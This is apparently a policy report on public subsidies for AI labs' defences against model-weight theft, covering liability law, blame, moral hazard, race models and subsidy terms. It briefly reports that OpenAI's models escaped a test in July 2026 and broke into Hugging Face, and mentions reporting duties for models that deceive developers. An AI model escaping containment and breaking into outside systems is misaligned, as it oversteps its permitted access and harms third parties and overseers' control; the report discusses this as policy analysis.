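Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can seek legal protection in advance by submitting a security product or service to the Department of Homeland Security, which can approve it at two levels. Designation limits the company's liability after an act of terrorism to an amount of insurance that the department sets. Certification adds a presumption that the contractor defence applies, which a victim can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application. The department reads the Act as allowing claims only against the seller, which protects customers that used the product.

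The department has approved whole security programmes, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadiums. In 2015 it approved technology from the cybersecurity company FireEye. A lab could plausibly seek approval for its system for guarding weights.

After a theft, though, the protection would apply only if the secretary of homeland security declared that an act of terrorism had occurred. The definition is broader than the terrorism insurance programme's because it does not require an intent to coerce, but the attacker must have used a method meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss to Americans or their institutions. Secretly copying a file does not fit that description neatly, though a later attack with the stolen model might fit better.

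Courts have had little chance to test the Act. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts claimed protection because a security firm working at the concert had a certification. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on its claim.

A lab that only accepted free briefings and tests would probably get no immunity under any of these laws. It would have a better chance with a detailed defence contract or an approved security programme. Following a government plan could still help the lab in an ordinary negligence case, because juries can treat compliance with official rules as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence.

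Government help can also strengthen the case against a lab. A company can often avoid liability for an outsider's crime that it could not have foreseen. A lab that had received a classified warning about a foreign agency's plans would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the theft.

### Proposals to make labs answer for more

Lawmakers in Congress have recently moved toward holding labs liable. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also allow civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

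The liability rule suits accidents better than theft. It fits cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But if a foreign agency steals a model and tells it to attack a hospital, the model does what its user intended. Unless the final text covers this case, the lab might not be liable for the attack.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a plan from November, criticises the contractor defence. It argues that legal protections for suppliers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even for risks they should have anticipated. This criticism of *Boyle* is fair, because the duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about.

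Under the plan, companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems. That would still leave a gap, since it would not cover carelessness that falls short of recklessness.

The plan would also station federal examiners inside frontier labs to check, among other things, whether safeguards protect each model from theft. Labs would find it harder to hide a weakness, but after a breach they could argue that a federal examiner had seen their safeguards and required no changes. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would give labs a similar argument.

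Strict liability would make that argument useless, because the company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes applying it to advanced AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified such activities by their risk of physical harm, so they would have to extend the doctrine to cover stolen data.

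The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability on frontier developers. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, which would help if a theft stayed hidden for a long time. The law would also cancel contracts that force someone else to cover a frontier developer's liability.

Another proposal, a Senate draft bill, would keep a test of reasonable care by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

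Some bills would instead limit labs' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would limit a developer's liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. An agreement with a federal agency could count as meeting these requirements. The published material would have to explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, but an explanation does not prove that the security works. The federal RISE Act of 2025 also offered developers conditional protection from liability in return for transparency, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

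The Illinois approach comes closest to what critics of public help should fear. A lab could sign a security agreement with the federal government and gain protection from lawsuits in Illinois, even if the officials who wrote the agreement never intended that.

### Who gets blamed in public

Before September 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers. They hired private companies that paid low wages, and screener turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent a year. The federal government set the rules, which allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. After the hijackings, Congress limited the airlines' liability, then created the Transportation Security Administration, which took over screening at more than 400 airports by November 2002.

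When screening failed again, people blamed the agency. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover testers had gotten fake weapons and explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The secretary of homeland security reassigned the agency's acting head. Hardly anyone held the airlines responsible, because they no longer did the screening.

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key to break into Microsoft's email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including America's commerce secretary and its ambassador to China. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

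The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture needed an overhaul. The attackers worked for a state, but the board did not treat that as an excuse for the company. The board could not fine anyone, but Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

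These two cases suggest that public blame tends to fall on whoever ran the part that failed. A lab that took advice from the NSA but ran its own systems would be in Microsoft's position. A lab that moved its models into a government-run data centre would be closer to the airlines' position after 2002, at least for failures of the building and its guards.

The comparison is inexact because Microsoft's customer was the victim and had not helped defend the service. An official panel also investigated the breach and published its findings. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the panel's members while they were examining the Salt Typhoon attacks on phone carriers.

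The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Officials at an agency that protects a lab also have reason to avoid blame, since the agency gets little credit for preventing thefts but could face an inquiry if one happens. It might therefore keep its advice vague or refuse to confirm that a lab was secure.

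The government might also blame the lab. The Army investigated the bombing in the Fluor case and found the contractor primarily responsible. That may well be correct, but the Army had also been responsible for the base. The dissenting justices expected Fluor to argue in court that the military was entirely or meaningfully to blame. Working with the government would not necessarily leave a lab with less of the blame.

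### When nobody can tell whose fault it was

Shared blame can weaken the efforts of both sides. Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if team members share the whole of their joint result and nobody can observe their separate efforts, no way of dividing the result gives all of them the right incentive.

Suppose a theft would cause $10 billion of blame, counting penalties, lost business and damaged careers. The lab and an agency would each bear half. Each can take a precaution that costs $30 million and cuts the chance of theft by half a percentage point. The precaution reduces the expected blame by $50 million, but the side that pays for it saves only $25 million, so neither side acts, even though each precaution is worth more than it costs.

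One of Holmström's remedies is a penalty that each team member bears in full. If a theft cost the lab $10 billion and the agency another $10 billion, each would cut its expected loss by $50 million by spending $30 million, so both would spend it. In practice, if both had made mistakes, the lab might still owe its full fine and the agency's head might still have to resign.

An agency does not lose money as a company does, so the agency's half of this bargain depends on politicians being willing to punish officials. Heavy penalties for both the agency and the lab also give them a shared reason to conceal a theft.

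Dividing the work more clearly avoids some of this. If the agency vets staff and the lab runs the network, an investigator may be able to tell whether the thief was a recruit the agency cleared or an intruder the lab's monitors missed. If both sides watch the same alarms, each can say it thought the other would respond.

### What payment does to a sense of duty

People often do things because they think they ought to, and money can change how they see the obligation. The best-known evidence comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), an experiment on late pick-ups at ten Israeli day-care centres. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

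Late pick-ups at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the other four centres. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare. They also suggested that parents may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild.

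A lab's managers might similarly come to see defence against spies as a service the government provides. They could tell a security chief who asks for more money that the NSA already tests the network. Researchers might become less patient with rules that slow them down.

But the experiment differs from a security subsidy. The parents paid a fine for arriving late, whereas a lab would receive money for improving its security. The fine was also small, and a much larger one would presumably have made parents arrive on time. Finally, parents knew the teachers they kept waiting, while a company's board may never have felt much guilt about harm to outsiders.

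A Swiss survey is closer in one respect, because it concerned payment for accepting a public burden. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents near a possible nuclear waste site whether they would accept it. About 51 per cent said yes, but only 25 per cent did when asked again with an offer of yearly compensation. The offer may have weakened the residents' sense of civic duty, though they may also have taken it as a sign of danger. No actual payment depended on their answers.

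Small payments may do the most damage. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, unpaid students raised the most for charity, students paid 10 per cent of what they collected raised slightly less, and students paid 1 per cent raised the least.

No one has run a comparable test inside an AI lab. Government involvement might even strengthen the sense of duty, since staff may take the rules more seriously after a classified briefing on how a foreign agency recruits people like them. It is plausible that government involvement weakens the sense of duty, but the evidence is much less direct than the evidence on bank guarantees or drilling bonds.

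### How much blame labs face now

Defenders of public help can reply that labs have little blame to pass on. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), three of these involve actual harm, and the fourth concerns models that deceive their developers. If a foreign agency copied a lab's weights, the lab would not have to report it under these laws until someone got hurt. Arnold and Llerena want labs to report model theft even when it has not yet caused harm.

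The penalties are small as well. State frontier AI laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $3 million every half hour. A cap that low could work like the day-care fine, with labs learning how little a violation costs. A federal draft from June would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasted a year.

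Labs may not notice a theft. Porcaro, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to learn that its own models had caused the Hugging Face breach, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A foreign intelligence service copying a file would try much harder to avoid attention.

Stock market rules may force companies to disclose some thefts. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material to investors. The rule lets the attorney general delay disclosure on national security grounds, and theft by a foreign intelligence service would be an obvious case for delay.

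Public help could therefore increase the blame a lab expects, if it makes thefts more likely to become known. Suppose a known theft would cost the lab $20 billion in penalties and lost business, but only one theft in five becomes known. The lab then expects to lose an average of $4 billion per theft. If government help halves the lab's share of the blame and changes nothing else, the expected loss falls to $2 billion. If government monitoring also means that three thefts in five become known, the expected loss rises to $6 billion.

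The State Department's discovery of the Microsoft breach shows that a government can spot an intrusion a company has missed. But the department was a customer, so it had nothing to hide. An agency that had helped guard a lab's model weights would share the embarrassment of a breach, and it could classify what it found.

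## Whether subsidised security would make labs race harder

Public help with security could speed up AI development in two ways. Security measures slow research, so help that reduces the delay lets a lab move faster. A model that nobody can steal is also worth more to whoever builds it, so better protection could give companies and countries more reason to race. Either effect could add to the danger even if thefts became rarer, because developers would have less time to make models safe.

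### What security costs in time

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security burdens an AI company mostly by slowing its work, and less through spending on staff and equipment. If a lab lets fewer employees access the weights, some employees find it harder to contribute. If it tells each team only about its own part of a model, fewer people can help with any given problem. Staff also resent much smaller restrictions, such as having to use a company phone.

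A lab that is only a few months ahead of its rivals can't accept much delay. Brundage thinks a single company couldn't sustain a security measure that halved its research speed or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Some traditional security methods could destroy a lab's lead. American labs can't require everyone to hold a security clearance, for example, because they depend on many foreign researchers. Labs therefore tighten security gradually, and Brundage expects them to stop well short of what would keep out the most capable states.

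Cash subsidies for security would do little to speed up a lab's research. Suppose a lab spends $30 billion a year on computing for research, and the government gives it $300 million for security that it would have bought anyway. That frees $300 million of the lab's own money, but a lab that can easily raise capital has already financed the research it thinks worthwhile, so it may raise $300 million less from investors. Even if it spent all the money on computing, its computing budget would grow by only 1 per cent. If research speed rose with the square root of computing, the lab would gain about two days of research progress a year.

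Help that removes the delay matters more. Suppose strict security slows research by 10 per cent, and publicly funded tools reduce the slowdown to 4 per cent. The table shows how much research a lab completes in a year, in months of work at its normal pace.

| Lab | No help | $300 million in cash | Tools that reduce the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must adopt strict security by law | 10.8 months | 10.9 months | 11.5 months |
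| Free to choose, and refuses strict security without better tools | 12 months | 12.1 months | 11.5 months |

The new tools speed up the first lab by about three weeks a year. They slow the second by about two weeks, because it now adopts strict security that it would otherwise have refused. Suppose each month of delay costs the second lab $1 billion, and strict security would save it $700 million a year in expected theft losses. With the old tools, the delay costs $1.2 billion a year, so the lab would refuse strict security even if someone else paid for all of it. With the new tools, the delay costs $480 million a year, so the lab accepts.

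Most labs are closer to the second case, since no law yet requires them to keep out foreign intelligence services. For them, research that makes strict security less of a nuisance should lead to more security and slightly slower progress. If Congress required SL4, the same research would mostly speed labs up.

Brundage is hopeful that the delay can be reduced, because almost all uses of AI, including most research, don't need direct access to the weights. A researcher can send questions to a model, or even adjust it, through a system that never releases the weights. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to support open designs for such systems, as well as confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a chip processes it. Single sign-on, which lets staff log in once instead of separately for every program, shows that a security tool can also make work easier.

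Data centres are the main exception to the rule that money changes speed very little. A lab that can raise billions of dollars may still have to wait for electricity, permits and buildings. If the government built a secure site and let labs train models there, or lent money to speed up construction on condition that the site was secure, labs would get more computing power as well as more protection. The first pilots in Nevo's plan avoid this because they would only run finished models, not train new ones. The later, full-scale sites could speed up the race a good deal, depending on who used them and for what.

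### When cheaper computing makes a race safer

A formal model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, helps to show what such a subsidy might do. In the model, companies compete to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys computing and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The amounts of each follow two equations:

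performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* set how productive a company is, while α and β set how quickly its results grow with computing. The most important number is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a company with a safety of 9 has a 90% chance of avoiding one. If a disaster happens, the winner loses the prize and every company suffers a loss.

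Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company with a safety level of 9 doubles its computing but splits it between safety and performance in the same proportions. If θ is 0.5, its chance of causing a disaster falls from 10 per cent to 8.5 per cent. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to 11.7 per cent, because the gain in performance reduces safety by more than the extra computing improves it. When all the companies are identical, making computing cheaper for everyone therefore reduces the risk only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example.

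Labs probably face a fairly high θ for theft, because a more capable model attracts more determined thieves and also more users, who give thieves more ways in.

#### Helping the leader or the laggard

The results are less obvious when the government helps only one company. Jensen and colleagues studied a race between two companies in which the leader gets twice as much performance from the same amount of computing. The government halves the price of computing for one or both companies. The table shows the results when each company can cause a disaster by itself.

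| How much harder safety gets as performance improves | Better company to subsidise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little or not at all | The laggard | Helping the leader would widen the gap, and the laggard would cut corners to keep up |
| Considerably | The leader | A bigger lead takes pressure off the leader, while the laggard would cut corners anyway |
| Very much | Neither, though helping the leader does less harm than helping the laggard | Cheaper computing improves performance faster than safety |

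If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better in almost every case, because it no longer matters much whether the laggard cuts corners. Theft could fit this case or the one where the laggard can also cause a disaster, depending on whether the thief wants the best model or will settle for any good one. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a related moral hazard, in which a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety compared with the winner. A lab that expects to lose has less reason to protect a prize that will probably go to someone else.

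A very large subsidy to any one company makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk, and few governments would want to hand the whole industry to one company. The result also assumes that companies care only about winning. A company that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep pushing ahead even with no rivals.

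Helping the lab that cares most about safety works reliably only when the labs differ greatly. If one lab thinks safety is very hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, helping the worried lab is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. When their views are closer, the subsidy can do harm. If the labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less cautious one. That lab would have cut corners to keep up, and a lead gives it less need to, whereas the cautious lab will not cut as many corners when it falls behind.

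Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and checked that each pattern held, but they didn't prove these results. They studied a subsidy for computing, which a company can use for either purpose, so their findings apply more directly to publicly funded data centres than to free security testing.

Their equations also cover help with safety alone, at least in the simple case of two identical companies and a θ of zero. Each company then spends on performance in proportion to the chance that no disaster happens. If cheaper safety raised that chance from 80 to 90 per cent, both companies would race harder, spending 12.5 per cent more on performance, because the prize would be more likely to survive. The chance of disaster would still halve. If better performance also made safety harder, the extra spending would undo part of that improvement.

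### What drivers did with safer cars

The best-known evidence for this kind of response comes from Sam Peltzman's study of American car safety rules. In the 1960s the federal government began to require seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies suggested that about 20 per cent more people would have died on the roads each year without the equipment. Peltzman argued in 1975 that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. The figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that there were more accidents and more pedestrian deaths.

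Later studies disagreed about how strongly drivers respond:

- Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used data on how many people in each American state wore seat belts. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign that people who wore them drove more carelessly.
- In a German study from the 1980s and early 1990s, some taxis in a Munich fleet had anti-lock brakes and others did not. The taxis with the better brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers who didn't know which were which rated their drivers as taking more risks.
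- Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington state. They suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips.
- Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied professional stock-car racing. Drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but fewer of them got hurt.

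The differences may arise because a taxi driver feels better brakes working every day and can use them to save time, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. A lab would know its protection had improved and could gain a great deal from moving faster, so it is more like the taxi or racing driver.

Suppose better security halves the yearly chance of theft from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, and a theft would do $500 billion of harm. Expected harm falls from $2 billion a year to $1 billion. If the lab responds by training a more dangerous model earlier, and the theft of that model would do $750 billion of harm, expected harm rises to $1.5 billion a year and half the benefit disappears. The whole benefit would disappear only if the lab moved to a model whose theft would do $1 trillion of harm.

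Subsidised security can make labs race harder only if the risk of theft is holding them back, and there is little sign that it holds them back much. Anthropic's policy used to require strong enough safeguards before the company went ahead, so free security could have let it move sooner. Since February 2026 the company has planned to go ahead with the protections it already has, so better protection against foreign states would remove few obstacles. If a law required strong security before training, labs would again have to wait for it, and public help in meeting the requirement would speed them up.

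### A bigger prize for the winner

Protecting a model also changes what a country gains by developing it first. Suppose two countries race to build a powerful AI system. Without theft, the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *B*. With probability *t*, the loser steals the winner's model, and both end up with the same outcome, *S*. The gain from winning over losing is then

[(1 − t) × W + t × S] − [(1 − t) × B + t × S] = (1 − t) × (W − B)

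After a theft, a country gets the same shared outcome whether it won or lost, so that outcome doesn't affect the gain from winning. If winning is worth $100 billion and losing $20 billion, an 80 per cent chance of theft reduces the gain from winning from $80 billion to $16 billion. Cutting the chance to 20 per cent quadruples the gain to $64 billion. These chances are far higher than those in the spending model because they are for theft by a determined state that keeps trying for as long as the winner's lead lasts.

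The effect on spending could be large. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, two equal rivals each spend an eighth of the gain from winning, if we ignore the risk of disaster and assume that performance grows with the square root of spending. If the gain rose from $16 billion to $64 billion, each would therefore raise its spending from $2 billion to $8 billion.

The formula assumes that each side is equally likely to steal from the other, but an American programme would protect only American models. Suppose the shared outcome is worth $50 billion to each country, and the United States cuts the chance that its rival steals an American model from 80 to 20 per cent, while its own chance of stealing the rival's model stays at 80 per cent. The American gain from winning rises from $16 billion to $46 billion. The rival's gain from winning also rises, from $16 billion to $34 billion, even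 though its own security hasn't changed, because losing is worse when it can no longer rely on espionage to catch up.

#### Why investors pay for models that states could steal

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan argued that each improvement in security makes investment and racing somewhat more attractive. He compared two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so the only group that might pay for it is one that thought advanced AI would benefit everyone and funded it as charity. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build advanced AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race.

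Jordan also noticed a problem with the argument. If it were right, investors should be reluctant to pay for the largest labs' models, because foreign states could almost certainly steal them. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build advanced AI.

Companies and countries probably want different things from the race. A lab's investors want revenue from customers, and few American customers would buy access to a stolen copy from a foreign intelligence service. The thief would also need many chips to serve them, and the lab may have a better model within months. Theft by a state therefore takes away only a small part of what investors hope to earn. But if a government wants a military or intelligence advantage, a rival's secret copy could take away most of that advantage.

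Better security also does little to intensify the race between American labs, because one lab can't openly sell another's stolen model. If a lab had a 2 per cent chance of losing its advantage through theft by an American rival, halving that chance would raise its expected gain from winning by only about 1 per cent. American labs are more likely to get each other's ideas by hiring people who know them, and stronger protection for the weights doesn't prevent that.

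The larger prize would therefore affect labs mostly through their governments. A government that expected to keep a lead might offer its labs more contracts, electricity and chips, and a rival government might do the same out of fear. Nobody has measured either effect. The possibility is still a reason to be careful with publicity, because advertising that a programme will make American AI impossible to steal gives China a reason to speed up before the protection works.

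Jordan leaves out the danger that a thief will misuse a model, and says the case for better security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about that.

### What a secure lead is good for

The opposite view is that a country with a secure lead can slow down. The two sides debated this on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion started by Trevor Levin (username tlevin), who works on AI policy for a philanthropic funder. Levin proposed that policy on catastrophic AI risk is mainly a matter of transparency and security for models that could dramatically speed up research. If somebody steals such a model, several competitors will be under enormous pressure to rush.

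Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that better security would reduce the pressure. Habryka gave two reasons, and considered the first more important:

- **Uncertainty.** A country that can't steal its rival's model also can't find out how good it is. Suppose two equally matched countries each see a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. Each invests more to be safe, sees the other doing the same, and invests more again. Habryka compared this to nuclear weapons, where knowing the size of an opponent's arsenal can calm a race.
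- **A short-lived lead.** A country has less reason to sprint towards advanced AI if its opponents could catch up almost immediately.

Habryka was unsure whether better security would make racing better or worse overall, and doubted that anyone could keep a determined state out.

Another commenter suggested letting rivals query a model without giving them the weights. Habryka agreed that this could bring many of the same benefits, but only if the rival could verify that it was using the lab's best model and that the lab hadn't secretly weakened it.

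Levin replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because counting an opponent's missiles doesn't give you any. Somebody who steals a model has it and can use it to do the research for the next one. A country with several thousand warheads also gains little from more, while a country that stops improving its AI may fear that an opponent with the same model will overtake it.

The same commenter argued that the real choice is when labs get strong security. Suppose a lab builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it. The American government then locks down the lab, but by then China is close behind and the United States has to race to stay ahead. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better position in negotiations.

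#### Twelve extra months

In Levin's example, Company X has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. Working at full speed, X needs four months to build a much better model and four more to build one that is far more capable than people. Company Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take it about 20 months.

If Y has a copy of X's model, X can't rule out that Y will finish in as little as five months. Without a copy, Y probably needs at least another 12 months to build an equally good model before it can begin, so X can count on about 17 months. The five-month figure seems to allow for only one of Y's two steps, but the 12-month advantage doesn't depend on that figure.

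X needs eight months at full speed to finish. With a 17-month lead, it could use half of its computing for safety and still finish in about 16 months. If its lead is five months, it can't be sure of winning even at full speed.

But a country can only use a lead that it knows it has, and Habryka's first objection still applies to both companies. Y, shut out of X's systems, might think X is closer to finishing than it is and take dangerous shortcuts. The 12 months would then make X more relaxed but Y more desperate. Levin's answer is transparency, in the hope that X would face enormous pressure to proceed carefully and negotiate with Y if the public learned almost immediately that X had reached this point. Levin was much more worried that X would proceed in secret and use the lead to grab power.

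Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia that supports the idea that trust and transparency both matter. In the model, two companies develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it improves, and a disaster would destroy all future profits for both. Each company wants to stop, but would rather confirm first that its rival has stopped. With little trust, both continue until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may both stop immediately or both race to disaster, and with high trust they almost always stop eventually.

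In this model, more transparency doesn't always help labs slow down. When trust is moderate, being able to check on a rival sooner can make each lab more willing to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes the better choice for both only when the checks are fast enough. Security that keeps out spies could therefore either help or hurt an attempt to slow down, unless a lab also lets its rivals verify what it is doing.

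### Whether labs have promised to slow down

Public money that protects a lab's lead could make the race safer if the lab uses the extra months to be careful, but it would do nothing for safety if the lab uses them to get further ahead. In the autumn of 2026, the head of a leading lab came closer than before to promising to use such a lead for caution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He argued that companies must use the extra time wisely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out what a law might require. Labs would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and give evaluators access from inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. After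 building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

In Levin's example, a wait of that length before each of company X's two steps would mean it needed 12 to 14 months instead of eight. It could take that long with a lead of 17 months, but not with a lead of five. So if Congress passed such a law, better protection against theft would make it easier for the United States to keep to the law, and harder for opponents to argue that the law would hand the race to China.

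Congress has passed no such law, and Amodei's proposal doesn't commit labs to slow down more if their lead becomes more secure. In the November essay, Amodei rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A lab that holds this view could still use some of its lead to be cautious, but it would also have a reason to keep most of it. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

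There is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down voluntarily. The November essay has a section on steps the company has already taken, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) leads with a delay to its training. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Anthropic accepted this delay even though its defences were not designed to stop the most capable states, so a lab can evidently accept some delay before it has a secure lead. But a single delay is a poor guide to what a lab would do if it believed a rival was about to overtake it.

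The American lead over China may also be too short for the safety work labs would need to do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. On this view, an extra year is useful but can't replace an agreement.

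Security may also arrive too late to protect a lead in AI. According to a summary of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, compared with the two to three years that Nevo proposed for a national programme. If labs build models that can automate most AI research before they reach SL5, a foreign state could steal one.

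That would be a reason to pay early for the measures that take longest to develop, even for someone who shares Lifland's doubts. If China refused a deal, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and it would have to go faster if a rival had a stolen model.

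## Ways of paying that keep labs spending and careful

A government that pays for lab security can attach terms that discourage a lab from cutting its own security budget or taking less care. No government has tried these terms on AI labs, but most have been used elsewhere, with documented cases of recipients getting around them.

### Paying a share of the bill

A matching subsidy counters crowding out, because a lab gets public money only when it spends its own. The match fails if the lab can get its share back from the seller.

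Around 1990, American states found a way to collect federal matching money without spending their own. The federal government pays at least half of what each state spends on Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes. Suppose a state pays a hospital $100 million and claims $50 million from the federal government. The hospital then returns $50 million to the state as a donation or a special tax. The state has spent nothing, and the hospital keeps $50 million of federal money. Extra payments to hospitals with many poor patients, a main channel for such schemes, rose from $1.4 billion in 1990 to $17.5 billion in 1992. Congress passed limits in 1991.

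A lab could make a similar deal with a cloud company. It might pay $100 million for secure hosting, claim half from the government and get a $50 million discount on ordinary computing. An auditor who checked only the security invoice would find nothing wrong.

A cap on the match protects the public budget but can remove the lab's incentive to spend more. If the government matches only the first $100 million and the lab already spends $200 million, any further spending goes unmatched, and the subsidy works like a block grant.

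### Requiring labs to keep spending

A spending floor counters crowding out by making public money conditional on the lab spending at least a set amount of its own money. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit with a floor set at the previous year's spending.

American schools show how such a floor can weaken over time. Federal grants for schools with many poor pupils come with rules against cutting local spending or using the grant to replace it. In 2004 the economist Nora Gordon found that local governments at first kept up their own funding when the grants rose, but offset much of the increase within three years. A floor based on past spending can't stop a district from raising its budget more slowly than it would have without the grant. At a lab whose budget was growing fast, the floor would fall even further below what the lab would have spent anyway.

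Basing the floor on recent spending also penalises a lab for spending more. In 1981 Congress created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. A company that spent an extra $12 million in one year received $3 million in credit. But the extra spending also raised its average by $4 million in each of the next three years, which cut its credit by $1 million a year, so the company only delayed $3 million of tax. Congress replaced the moving average in 1989.

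The proposed AI credit could be harsher, because a lab that spent $300 million on a secure building one year and $100 million the next would fail the test in the second year and lose the whole credit. A better spending floor would start from accounts audited before the government announced the programme and rise with the lab's computing budget.

#### Relabelling

Labs could also meet a spending floor by counting other spending as security. A lab that spends $30 billion a year on computing could report another $300 million of security spending by relabelling 1 per cent of that computing as monitoring. The proposed AI credit would make this easier, because security is only one of the eight fields it covers.

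When China offered lower taxes to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales, many companies relabelled other spending as research. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled. A narrow list of eligible items would help, as long as auditors applied the same list to the years before the subsidy.

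A spending floor also needs a penalty. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety research team. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. One of the team's leaders said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The pledge was voluntary, so OpenAI lost no public money by breaking it.

### A $1 billion programme on two sets of terms

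Suppose five labs are each like the one in the spending model, which spends $782 million a year on security without help. The government has $1 billion to spend over three years, or about $67 million per lab per year. It can offer the money in two ways:

- **Block grant.** Each lab gets $67 million a year with no conditions.
- **50 per cent match with a floor.** Each lab must keep spending $782 million of its own money. The government pays half of anything above that, up to $67 million a year.

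Assume for now that the accounts are honest, that the labs' budgets would otherwise stay flat and that extra security doesn't slow research.

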